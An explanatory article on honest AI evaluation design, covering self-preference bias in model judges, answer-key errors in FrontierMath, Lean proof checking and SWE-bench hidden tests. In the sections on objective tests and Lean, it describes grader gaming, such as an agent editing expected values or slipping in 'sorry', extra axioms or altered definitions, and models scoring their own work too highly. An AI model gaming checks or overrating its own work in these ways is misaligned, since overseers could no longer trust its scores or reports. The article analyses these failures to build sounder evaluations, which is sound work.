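# Designing honest AI evaluations with objective tests and structural limits on outputs

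## Why a model's verdict on its own work is weak evidence

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. An evaluator gives the system a set of tasks, records its outputs and scores each one. Developers rely on the scores to decide what to release, and outsiders rely on them to estimate how fast the field is moving. Most systems tested today are language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and produce text in reply to text. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks given to many models.

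A grader is a program, a person or another model that turns an output into a score. If the model answers one question and stops, the grader can assess only the answer. Many models now work as agents, taking many steps with tools such as a command line or a browser, with the result of each step feeding into the next. The harness is the software around the model that supplies the tools, memory and instructions. The transcript is the full record of an agent's actions and observations in one attempt.

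An evaluation is honestly designed when its result does not depend on having the tested model, or a closely related one, judge the tested model's work.

### One task, three graders

Suppose we ask a model to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The median is the middle value of the sorted list, or the mean of the two middle values if the list has even length. The model's function sorts the list and returns the element just past the halfway point. This gives the right answer for 3, 1, 2, but for 1, 2, 3, 4 it returns 3 instead of 2.5.

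A model asked whether its function works may well reply that it handles every case. That reply comes from the same process that left out lists of even length, and if nothing in that process brought up the even case while the model was writing the code, there is little reason to expect it in the summary. A second model can also mark the code out of ten. A language model in this role is a model judge, often called "LLM-as-a-judge" in the literature. It may catch the mistake, but it may also give 8 to a short, tidy function with a sensible name. A program can instead call the function on a handful of lists and compare each result with the known median. The function fails this test on 1, 2, 3, 4, no matter who wrote it.

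Passing wrong work is a false accept, and failing correct work is a false reject. The test program can make both errors. The faulty function would have passed if the program's author had tested it only on lists of odd length. But anyone can read the test cases, find the gap and fix it for every future model, whereas a model's mistaken opinion of its own code can't be inspected and corrected in this way.

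### Self-report, self-scoring and family scoring

"Self-grading" covers three arrangements. In a self-report, the model states that it succeeded, typically at the end of a long job, and the evaluator records the statement as the result. In self-scoring, the model marks its own answer in a separate conversation, often with no label to show who wrote it. In family scoring, a larger, newer or differently tuned model from the same developer marks the answer.

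Self-report is weaker evidence than self-scoring or family scoring because it involves no second reading of the work. Self-scoring at least requires one. Family scoring seems better still because the judge is a different model, but models in the same family tend to share training data and components, so they presumably share some blind spots and preferences.

In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models that handle both images and text write captions for 4,500 images. Each model then scored all 54,000 captions twice, once with human-written captions for reference and once without, which produced about 1.3 million scores. After the researchers adjusted for lenient and harsh judges, all 12 models scored their own captions above the group's average for those captions. InternVL2.5-8B had the largest gap, at 3.02 standard deviations. Some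 model families also showed mutual preference. LLaVA-1.5, for example, favoured captions from other LLaVA models, which makes a model from the same family a doubtful choice of independent judge. Koyama and colleagues suspect that reused components and overlapping training data cause this preference, but they did not vary either one to test that.

### Why a higher score for itself does not prove bias

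Self-preference bias is a model judge's tendency to score its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. A strong model that ranks its own answers above a weak model's may be right, so researchers can't distinguish accuracy from favouritism by looking only at the gap between the two scores.

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a measure of bias that leaves out the score a judge gives a rival. The DBG score is the difference between the scores that the biased judge and a gold judge give to the biased judge's own answers. A gold judgment is the best available estimate of an answer's worth from a source with no stake in it. If a judge gives its own answers 8.2 out of 10 on average and gold judgments put them at 7.5, the bias is 0.7. The older measure subtracts the rival's score from the judge's score for itself, so its result can change even when the judge scores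 its own answers the same way. In this example, it would show 2.2 if the rival got 6.0, suggesting gross favouritism, but −0.2 if the rival got 8.4, suggesting modesty.

The ten-point scale is only for illustration. The published score uses win rates, the share of head-to-head comparisons in which an answer comes out on top. Let model $A$ judge its own answer $r_A$ against a rival's answer $r_B$. Write $\delta$ for the true difference in quality and $b_A$ for the extra credit that $A$ gives itself. The probability that $A$ picks its own answer is then

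$$P(r_A \succ r_B) = \sigma(\delta + b_A),$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. An unbiased judge would pick $r_A$ with probability $\sigma(\delta)$. The DBG score is the average difference over all prompts:

$$\text{DBG} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(\delta + b_A) - \sigma(\delta)\right].$$

The DBG score is zero for a fair judge and positive for one that favours itself. Because the win rate follows an S-shaped curve, a bias of fixed size moves it most when the two answers are close in quality and hardly at all when one is far better. A small DBG score from unevenly matched answers is therefore weak evidence of fairness.

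For the gold judgments, Chen and colleagues pooled the verdicts of three models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3) and took the judges under test from other families. They drew 500 prompts from each of three datasets and showed every pair of answers to the judge under test in both orders, because judges often favour an answer for its position. When Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compared its answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, it picked its own 52.3% of the time, while the Llama model picked Qwen's 50.0% of the time. The gold judgments favoured Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen slightly underrated its own answers. Without subtracting the gold figure, the result would have looked like mild favouritism.

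Small models did much worse. Against the same Llama opponent, Qwen2.5-Instruct had a DBG score of 41.7 percentage points at half a billion parameters and 2.1 at 14 billion. Style seems to account for part of the effect, because the score of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 points to 7.2 after DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both sides' answers in the same style.

On 100 prompts, human annotators gave the stronger of two models a win rate of 63%, and the panel used as the gold standard gave it 66%, but the panel and the annotators agreed on only 74% of individual comparisons. A DBG score of two or three points is no larger than the gap between those win rates, so I would not build an argument on it. I would give more weight to the scores of 20 and 40 points, which are far larger than the gap.

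### How far judges differ

Other studies measured self-bias differently and found that models can overrate or underrate their own work by wide margins. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the rating each judge gave its own answers with the average rating from the other judges. On Arena Hard, a public benchmark, GLM-4-Flash rated itself 90% higher than the other judges did, and GPT-4o rated itself 38% lower. On the paper's own dataset, the differences ranged from −21% to +56%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the average can also be biased, since if most judges prefer long-winded answers, the average will reflect that preference.

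Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to hold answer quality constant. Twenty models answered 100 prompts, and two outside models scored every answer on a ten-point scale. Answers within a quarter of a point of each other counted as equal. Each model then judged its own answers against equally good ones, in both orders, and the researchers counted how often it picked its own both times. They then subtracted a baseline rate, which was how often the same judge chose a pre-selected answer when both answers came from other models.

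Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of the pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3% against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −0.229. Of the twenty models, eight were biased towards their own answers, nine were biased against them, and three had a bias near zero.

The baseline counts every pair of outside answers twice, with each answer pre-selected once, so it equals half the share of pairs on which the judge gives a consistent verdict. This corrects for how decisive a judge is, but if a judge likes bulleted lists and also writes them, the baseline doesn't remove the effect of that preference. Some of the measured bias may therefore be ordinary taste that happens to match the judge's own habits.

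This variation between judges is a bigger problem for evaluation designers than a uniform tendency of models to favour themselves would be. Designers could subtract a constant bias, but one that changes in size and sign from judge to judge has to be measured for each judge against a gold standard. An evaluator who has a gold standard for the whole test hardly needs the judge.

### The dispute over narcissism

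In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) accept that judges often vote for their own wrong answers, but question the usual explanation, self-preference. A judge that got a problem wrong is likely to have trouble recognising the right solution, so its vote may be close to random. Earlier studies would count every such vote for the judge's own answer as self-preference.

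One control for self-preference uses questions on which the judge's answer was wrong or inferior. It measures the probability that the judge votes for its own answer over a reference answer, then repeats the measurement with the judge's answer replaced by another model's answer that also lost to the reference. Because the second comparison doesn't include the judge's own answer, only the amount by which the first probability exceeds the second counts as self-preference.

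On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 54.1%, and 20.0 points of that remained after the control. Llama-3.2-3B's figure fell from 30.6% to −5.1 points, meaning that it favored other models' wrong answers slightly more than its own. Across reproductions of four earlier studies and 37,448 evaluation pairs, Roytburg and colleagues attribute 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty and treat the other 10.4% as real. Half of the experiments lost statistical significance. Some of the largest remaining effects are based on few cases (Qwen2.5-72B had only 20 wrong answers on MATH-500), and Roytburg and colleagues do not dispute that the bias exists.

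Chen and colleagues found less bias in larger models, whereas on several tasks here the larger models kept the larger excess. These findings can both hold because the total bias in a win rate depends on how often the judge's answer is worse and how often the judge votes for it anyway. If a judge's answer is worse in 10% of comparisons and it votes for itself in 60% of those, it gains 6 unearned percentage points in its win rate. If its answer is worse in 60% of comparisons and it votes for itself in 40% of those, it gains 24.

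The finding seems to weaken the case for self-scoring further. A wrong answer that the judge passes is a false accept, whatever made the judge pass it. The finding also casts doubt on the obvious remedy, which is to use a judge from an unrelated model family. That would fix most of the problem if self-recognition were the main cause, but if judges cannot spot errors on questions they cannot answer, an unrelated judge of similar ability will pass many of the same errors. A check that needs no skill at the task, such as comparing a number with an answer key, does not have this problem.

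### What model judges do well

Model judges became popular for good reasons. Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, an early benchmark built around them, in 2023. Yang and colleagues restate figures in which GPT-4 agreed with people on 80–85% of comparisons, about as often as people agreed with each other (81–82%). Model judges can also mark essays, advice and summaries, which have no answer key, and they are cheaper than human markers. Yang and colleagues paid $77.81 to have two models mark 2,000 answers and estimated that human marking would cost $5,000 to $7,500.

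A judge can agree with people most of the time and still produce a badly skewed ranking if its disagreements mostly favour one side. Suppose a model judges 100 comparisons between its own answers and a rival's, which people would split 50 to 50. If it agrees with people on 85 and favours itself in the other 15, it reports a 65% win rate for itself. Agreement with people also shows only that the judge shares their preferences, and on a technical question people may prefer the wrong answer. Panels and more structured marking can make a judge more reliable, but its verdict is still an opinion rather than an independently established fact.

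### A current case: how much of Anthropic's research Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude performs. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic estimated that 26% of the work was at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that none was at AL5.

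IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then studied how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader assigned the level of AI involvement. This is family scoring, though the grade concerns who did the work rather than how good it was. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* noted that Anthropic itself acknowledged the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

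The studies above measured preferences between answers, so they don't show the direction of any error here. But the headline figure of 26% is sensitive to the boundary between AL3 and "leads", the next step up. More than 90% of the work is rated AL3 or higher, so roughly two thirds is at AL3 exactly. If the grader moved a tenth of that work up a step, 26% would become about 32%. A consistent bias would distort the level but leave most of the rise since February intact. A person could test for one by rating a random sample of the tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

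The answer matters because Anthropic's safety commitments refer to automated research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the company's August risk report with access to non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

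METR also measured the pace of progress at the company, as distinct from Claude's share of the work. Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Benchmark scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The two figures need not match, because an individual's speed-up can differ from the company's, but METR treated the staff estimates as very weak evidence, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported. METR was also wary of the benchmark figure, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real gain.

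Outside review also has limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder for others to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

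### Objective tests and structural limits

An objective test checks a model's work against something outside the model, such as an answer key, the result of running a program, or an observed event. It is meant to keep the opinions of the model and related models out of the score. In the median example, the outside reference is the number 2.5.

Checking the work with a program is not enough when the model can act on its surroundings. An agent that can edit the list of expected medians can make a faulty function pass, even though the program still compares the numbers correctly. This is grader gaming, which means earning a high score without doing the intended task. An agent might also come across the answer online or in a leftover file during the test, which is called solution contamination. Both produce an unearned pass, which does not reflect the ability the task was meant to measure.

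A structural limit restricts what a model can submit, change or access during an evaluation, and the set-up enforces it whatever the model tries. It is meant to stop the model from passing without doing the task. For the median function, the evaluator might accept only the function itself, keep the expected values on a machine the model cannot access, and run hidden tests, which the model could not see while it worked.

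Training contamination is harder to deal with because it happens before the evaluation starts, when the model learns from data that includes the test material. In *Position*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) mainly address this problem and selective reporting by developers, although the paper's subtitle ends "Don't Let AI Be Its Own Judge". They call for evaluation that is "robust by construction rather than reliant on courtesy or goodwill" and sketch a scheme named PeerBench, which would run tests in a sealed environment, keep replacing old questions with new ones and delay publication of the test material. They offer PeerBench as a supplement to open benchmarks and leave its reliability guarantees to further research.

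## Answer keys and proof checkers

An answer key is a list of correct answers that the evaluator prepares before the test. The grader has to find the model's answer in the output and decide whether it matches the key. The grader can make a mistake at either step, and the key itself can contain errors.

### Matching an answer to the key

Suppose a question is about the chance of getting exactly one head in two tosses of a fair coin. The author has to word it so that only one answer is right, for instance by asking for a probability, since "fairly likely" would otherwise be a reasonable reply. The answer in the key is 1/2. The prompt includes an instruction to finish with a line that starts with "Answer:", and the grader extracts the text after it. The grader then normalises this text by removing differences that shouldn't count, such as spaces, capital letters or a final full stop, and compares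 the result with the key, either as text or as a number.

Here are four correct outputs and the result of each kind of comparison:

| Last line of the output | Same text as the key? | Same number as the key? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer: 1/2 | yes | yes |
| Answer: 0.5 | no | yes |
| Answer: one half | no | no number found |
| So the probability is 1/2. | nothing extracted | nothing extracted |

The text comparison passes one of the four and the numerical comparison passes two. A looser grader that searched the whole output for "1/2" would pass the last line, but it would also pass a model that wrote "1/2 is tempting, but the answer is 1/3". Rounding causes a similar problem. If the key is 1/3, the grader needs some tolerance to pass 0.33, but a tolerance of 0.01 also passes 0.34.

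False rejects like these can change how models rank, because models write differently and won't all lose the same share of points. A model that often spells out its numbers would lose points on correct answers because of their format.

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of original mathematics problems, avoids most of this by controlling the form of the submission. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours. The model can reason and run Python code as it works, but it must submit its answer as a Python function that takes no input and returns an object of a stated type, often an integer. The scorer runs the function for at most 30 seconds and awards one point or none. It doesn't have to search prose for the answer, and it can compare 1/2 and 0.5 as values. The harness also forces a submission once the conversation reaches 660,000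 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so a model is less likely to score zero only because it never stopped to answer.

Some FrontierMath answers are algebraic expressions, so the scorer may have to recognise that $(x+1)^2$ and $x^2+2x+1$ are equal. Algebra software does this well for simple expressions, but if the answers can contain enough kinds of function, no program can decide whether two expressions are equal in every case. This is a good reason to ask for an integer where the problem allows it.

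Another remedy is to have a model compare the output with the key. This is much simpler than judging quality, but models still make mistakes. Researchers who cleaned up Omni-MATH, a collection of about 4,400 competition-level problems, had two model judges grade answers from five models. The choice of judge changed both the scores and the ranking. Human auditors reviewed the judges' disagreements on sound questions and found that one judge, Omni-Judge, was wrong in 96.4% of them. The judges also disagreed more often on harder problems, which matter most when comparing strong models.

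### Hard to solve, easy to check

Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some trial and error, but anyone can confirm them by multiplying 83 by 97. Designers look for problems that are easier to check than to solve, because the grader can then be far less capable than the model.

Multiplying the factors also works without a key, because the evaluator doesn't need to know them in advance. Epoch AI relies on this for its *FrontierMath* collection of unsolved math problems, which were chosen so that a program can check a proposed solution. The alternative would be to read research papers, which Epoch AI describes as laborious and error-prone even for people. It does not trust AI systems to do this accurately for advanced material.

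The original FrontierMath problems have known answers. According to systems-analysis.ru, the designers wanted a guess to have less than a 1% chance of being correct, which rules out ordinary multiple choice, and they wanted checking scripts to run in under a minute. Other mathematicians reviewed the problems blind.

Requiring answers that are easy to check narrows the test. The pilot set of open problems leans towards combinatorics and number theory because those fields gave Epoch AI the most problems that a program could check. Much of mathematics consists of arguments that don't end in a number. First Proof, a challenge set by research mathematicians, asks for whole proofs, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that their correctness is hard to establish without expert review. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reported that the best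 model got "six or seven" of the second batch of ten problems right, where an answer key would have given one number.

This trade-off may become harder to avoid. According to a newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI in math*, designers of new reasoning benchmarks will have to give up at least one of four conveniences: text-only tasks, short tasks, easy grading, and human experts who still outperform the models.

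Grading against a key also gives full credit for a right answer reached by wrong reasoning. A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. A model with access to Python can use a sounder method that still isn't a proof, computing the first few cases, guessing the pattern and submitting the value that the pattern gives. Full credit is appropriate if the evaluator wants to know how often the model produces right results, but not if the score is meant to measure the ability to construct a mathematical argument, because a match with the key doesn't show how the model reached its answer.

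### When the key is wrong

A mistake in the key usually turns correct work into a false reject. Let $p$ be the share of questions that a model can really answer, $e$ the share with a faulty key, and $m$ the chance that the model's answer happens to match a faulty key. If the faults fall evenly on easy and hard questions, the expected score is

$$s = (1-e)\,p + e\,m.$$

Since there are many ways to be wrong, $m$ is normally close to zero and the highest possible score is about $1-e$. With faults in 7% of questions, a model that can answer every question scores 93% and one that can answer four fifths of them scores 74%. With faults in 42%, the two models score 58% and 46%, so the gap between them shrinks from 19 percentage points to 12. A model trained on the key can match the faulty entries too, so a score well above $1-e$ is a sign of contamination.

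The values of 7% and 42% come from FrontierMath. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* repeated the original estimate that 7% of problems had a fatally ambiguous question, an error in the key or an error in the checking script. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably valid. After a human review, Epoch AI released a second version on 12 June that addressed errors in 42% of problems. It corrected 123 and removed 5 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3, and corrected 12 and removed 7 of the 50 in Tier 4, the hardest tier.

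The 42% may include less serious faults that were not included in the 7%. Even so, the flags for fatal errors alone were nearly five times the original estimate, on a benchmark that specialists had written and vetted.

Reported scores are much higher on the corrected version. Before the correction, GPT-5.4 Pro held the record with 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. On the corrected version, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, and GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. These are different models, so the figures don't separate the effect of the correction from real progress. But only 31 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems were unchanged after the review. If every fault had caused correct answers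 to be marked wrong, no model could have scored above 62% on the old Tier 4 without luck or access to the answer key.

The faulty key may also have distorted a forecast. In October 2025, Epoch AI counted that models had collectively solved 57% of FrontierMath problems at least once, and estimated that the models of that time could solve at most 70%. The later review left 58% of the problems unchanged. The closeness of 57% and 58% could be a coincidence, since a model can sometimes match the key even when the question is flawed. It could also mean that the models had few sound questions left to solve.

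Other benchmarks have comparable problems. The team that cleaned up Omni-MATH edited 14.6% of its problems and tagged another 5.6% as unsuitable for exact matching. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions written by experts in many fields. Reviewers used expert checks and model cross-checks to certify 668 of them, about 27%, as correct in both wording and answer, then began revising the faulty ones they could fix. An uncertified question isn't necessarily wrong, so the remaining 73% is closer to an upper limit on the error rate than an estimate of it.

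Models can help find such faults because reviewers can check the questions on which a strong model disagrees with the key. The final decision should rest with people or a calculation; otherwise, the model under test will help write its own key. If reviewers check only the questions on which models disagree with the key, they will correct false rejects but miss mistakes that the key and the models share, so their corrections can only raise scores. Reviewing a random sample of the unflagged questions would give an estimate of how many shared mistakes remain.

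### Letting a program check the whole proof

Mathematicians can have a program check an entire argument if they write it in a formal language, one precise enough to leave nothing to interpretation. Lean is the language that recurs in this field. Here is a Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```lean
theorem even_add_even (a b : Int)
    (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k) (hb : ∃ m, b = 2 * m) :
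    ∃ n, a + b = 2 * n := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m, by omega⟩
```

The first three lines state that if the integer $a$ is twice some $k$ and $b$ is twice some $m$, then $a+b$ is twice some $n$. The other lines are the proof. They name $k$ and $m$, set $n$ to $k+m$, and leave the arithmetic to `omega`, an automatic procedure for sums with integers. Lean expands this into a much longer proof with every step spelled out, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic.

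Only the kernel has to be right. If `omega` has a bug or a language model makes a mistake, and either produces a bad step, the kernel rejects the proof. The verdict therefore doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how confident the author sounded. A model's proof can be ugly, or too long for anyone to read, and still be certain. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI cautions that Lean itself surely has bugs, but expects false accepts from them to be exceedingly rare and fairly easy to recognise.

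The kernel certifies only the formal statement, which may not be what the mathematician meant. For example, it is true on paper that subtracting 1 from a whole number and then adding 1 gives the number back. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 0 − 1 is 0, adding 1 gives 1, and the formal version is false at zero. A model could "disprove" the claim in one line and pass. The opposite mistake is to include a condition that no number satisfies, which makes the theorem trivially true. Software can't rule out such mismatches because the informal statement has no exact form to compare against, so people have to read the formal version. They can also test it by deriving simple consequences that they know to be true, and a surprisingly short solution to a famous problem is a reason to reread the statement.

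Extra assumptions are easier to detect. As mvidmar explains in *The AI Architect*, Lean has a keyword, `sorry`, that marks a step as assumed without proof. An author can also declare a new axiom, or change a definition so that familiar symbols express a claim that is easier to prove. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, which exposes `sorry` and any new axioms but not a changed definition. A structural limit on the model's output is safer. The evaluator keeps the official statement and its definitions, the model supplies only a proof, and a separate checker confirms that the proof establishes that exact statement without extra axioms. Epoch AI uses Comparator, a checker that the organisation behind Lean designed to withstand deliberate attempts to cheat.

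FrontierMath Erdős combines these parts in one benchmark. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of them, picked 68 that were important, difficult and still open in August 2026. Google's Formal Conjectures project had already formalised 50 of them in Lean. Epoch AI directed AI to formalise the other 18. It acknowledges that errors may remain and is looking for more expert reviewers. Those 18 statements need the most scrutiny, because an error in the AI's formalisation could make a problem easy for the model being tested.

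Each of five models got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems and the other four models solved none. Astra solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups. Epoch AI reported those results separately and left Astra's official score at 3%. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

That score may well understate what the models can do, because a model that finds a correct argument still has to translate it into Lean within the budget. In May 2026 an OpenAI model settled another of Erdős's problems, the unit distance conjecture, with an 18-page proof. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that nobody had added to Lean's library. A benchmark that accepts only formal proofs can easily reject a correct argument like that one.

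### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people prepared the manuscripts with help from the model that had found the arguments, and the model then formalised each argument in Lean. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (noze, 2026) points out that someone still has to read the formal statements. Lean's kernel checks the steps independently of the model, but the model itself translated the arguments into Lean. Lean also can't detect whether somebody else had already published an argument, as mvidmar noted.

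The next release was far larger and much less thoroughly checked. On 6 October OpenAI put 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model online, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model produced them in an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that some of the unformalised results could contain errors.

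Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The error invalidated a central argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the error, but Infobae credits outside experts. A proof checker is good at stopping this kind of failure because its kernel rejects false steps, and a formal proof can't use an earlier result unless that result is also proved or openly stated as an assumption.

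Three withdrawals out of 722 don't give an error rate, because nobody had checked all the rest. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, Infobae reports, but thinks that some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the majority that lack a Lean proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory, and told New Scientist that seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a formal check. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae. That would have taken OpenAI little effort and spared mathematicians a good deal of checking.

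Lean can confirm a theorem, but calculating a success rate also requires knowing how many problems the model failed to solve. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe announced AI solutions as "a numerator without a denominator". OpenAI did give a rough denominator here, of 4,000 problems. If each family answered one of them, the model solved about 9%, but a family may cover more than one problem, and some of the unformalised results may be wrong. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would let others see what kinds of problem it fails on.

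It is also unclear who chose the problems. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some were too specialised, or too contrary to expert opinion, for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of them, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this. If the model did pose them, each Lean proof is still valid, but the 9% is weak evidence of how the model would do on problems that other people choose. FrontierMath Erdős doesn't have this weakness, because Bloom chose all 68 problems before the benchmark run.

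## Running submitted code against hidden tests

Programmers usually check software by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with what should happen. They rarely prove it correct. SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, grades coding agents by the same method, and a screened version of the benchmark became the usual measure of how well AI can program.

### From a bug report to a score

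Open-source projects keep their code and its change history in a repository. Users report bugs or request features in posts called issues. To resolve an issue, a developer submits a pull request, a proposed change that often adds tests along with the new code. SWE-bench pairs 2,294 issues from 12 Python projects with the changes that resolved them, according to *UTBoost* (2025), a paper on the benchmark's tests.

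One of the tasks comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The issue points out that Django's login function queries the database even when nobody has entered a username. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the grading, which goes like this:

1. The evaluator restores the repository to its state just before the developers fixed the issue, and gives the agent the text of the issue.
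2. The agent edits the code and submits a patch, a list of lines to add and remove. The developers' own patch is the reference fix. Here it added two lines that make the function stop early if the username or password is missing.
3. The harness applies the agent's patch and runs tests that failed on the old code and pass with the reference fix. For this issue, a test could call the login function without a username and count the database queries.
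4. The harness also runs tests that passed both before and after the reference fix, to check that ordinary logins and other features still work.
5. The agent solves the task only if its patch passes every test. It never sees the tests.

Running submitted code against hidden tests looked like a clear example of objective grading. The score doesn't depend on any model's opinion, and the agent can fix the bug in its own way. The tests come from maintainers of real software, and the reference fix shows that each task can be solved. If the agent can't tamper with the test results, only the tests themselves have to be trusted.

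Some of the original SWE-bench tests were unreliable, so OpenAI hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 tasks, with three reviewing each one. The 500 tasks that remained became SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Epoch AI later described the benchmark's error rate as relatively low. Its main reservation was that the tasks were easy, since an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of them within an hour.

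### How grading errors change a score

Let $p$ be the share of tasks on which a model's patch is really correct. The false-reject rate $r$ is the share of correct patches that the tests fail, and the false-accept rate $a$ is the share of wrong patches that they pass. The reported score is then

$$\text{observed pass rate} = p(1-r) + (1-p)a.$$

With $r = 0.2$ and $a = 0.1$, four models would score as follows:

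| True solve rate | Correct patches that pass | Wrong patches that pass | Observed pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 8% | 24% |
| 60% | 48% | 4% | 52% |
| 80% | 64% | 2% | 66% |
| 100% | 80% | 0% | 80% |

The errors multiply every gap between models by $1 - r - a$, which is 0.7 here, so the 20-point gap between the models at 60% and 80% shrinks to 14 points. The two kinds of error cancel out for a model with a true rate of one third. They raise the measured rates of models weaker than that and lower those of stronger ones.

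False rejects also make up a growing share of failures as models improve. When a model's true solve rate is 60%, it is marked as failing 48% of the tasks, and a quarter of those failures are false rejects. At 95%, it is marked as failing 23.5%, and about four fifths of those failures are false rejects. A benchmark can therefore seem reliable for years and then seem unreliable, although its tests haven't changed.

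The equation uses the same $r$ and $a$ for every model, but false rejects probably affect some models more than others, as they do with answer formats. Suppose two models both solve 80% of the tasks, but one has an $r$ of 0.1 and the other 0.2 because the first is better at guessing what the tests expect. The first will score 74% and the second 66%. Leaderboard readers would usually take an eight-point lead as a real difference in ability.

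### What OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting the score. It examined the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

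OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had faults serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible. In 35.5% of all the tasks, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the task description didn't mention. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

The 59.4% is a share of the 138 tasks OpenAI audited. It comes to 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500 in the benchmark. OpenAI did not audit the other 362, which o3 usually solved. A model that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6%, not far above the record at the time. The audit was also likely to miss most false accepts, because OpenAI picked tasks that o3 often failed, and a task whose tests accept incorrect code is more likely to be counted as solved.

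OpenAI also found signs of training contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which was not specified in the issue. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

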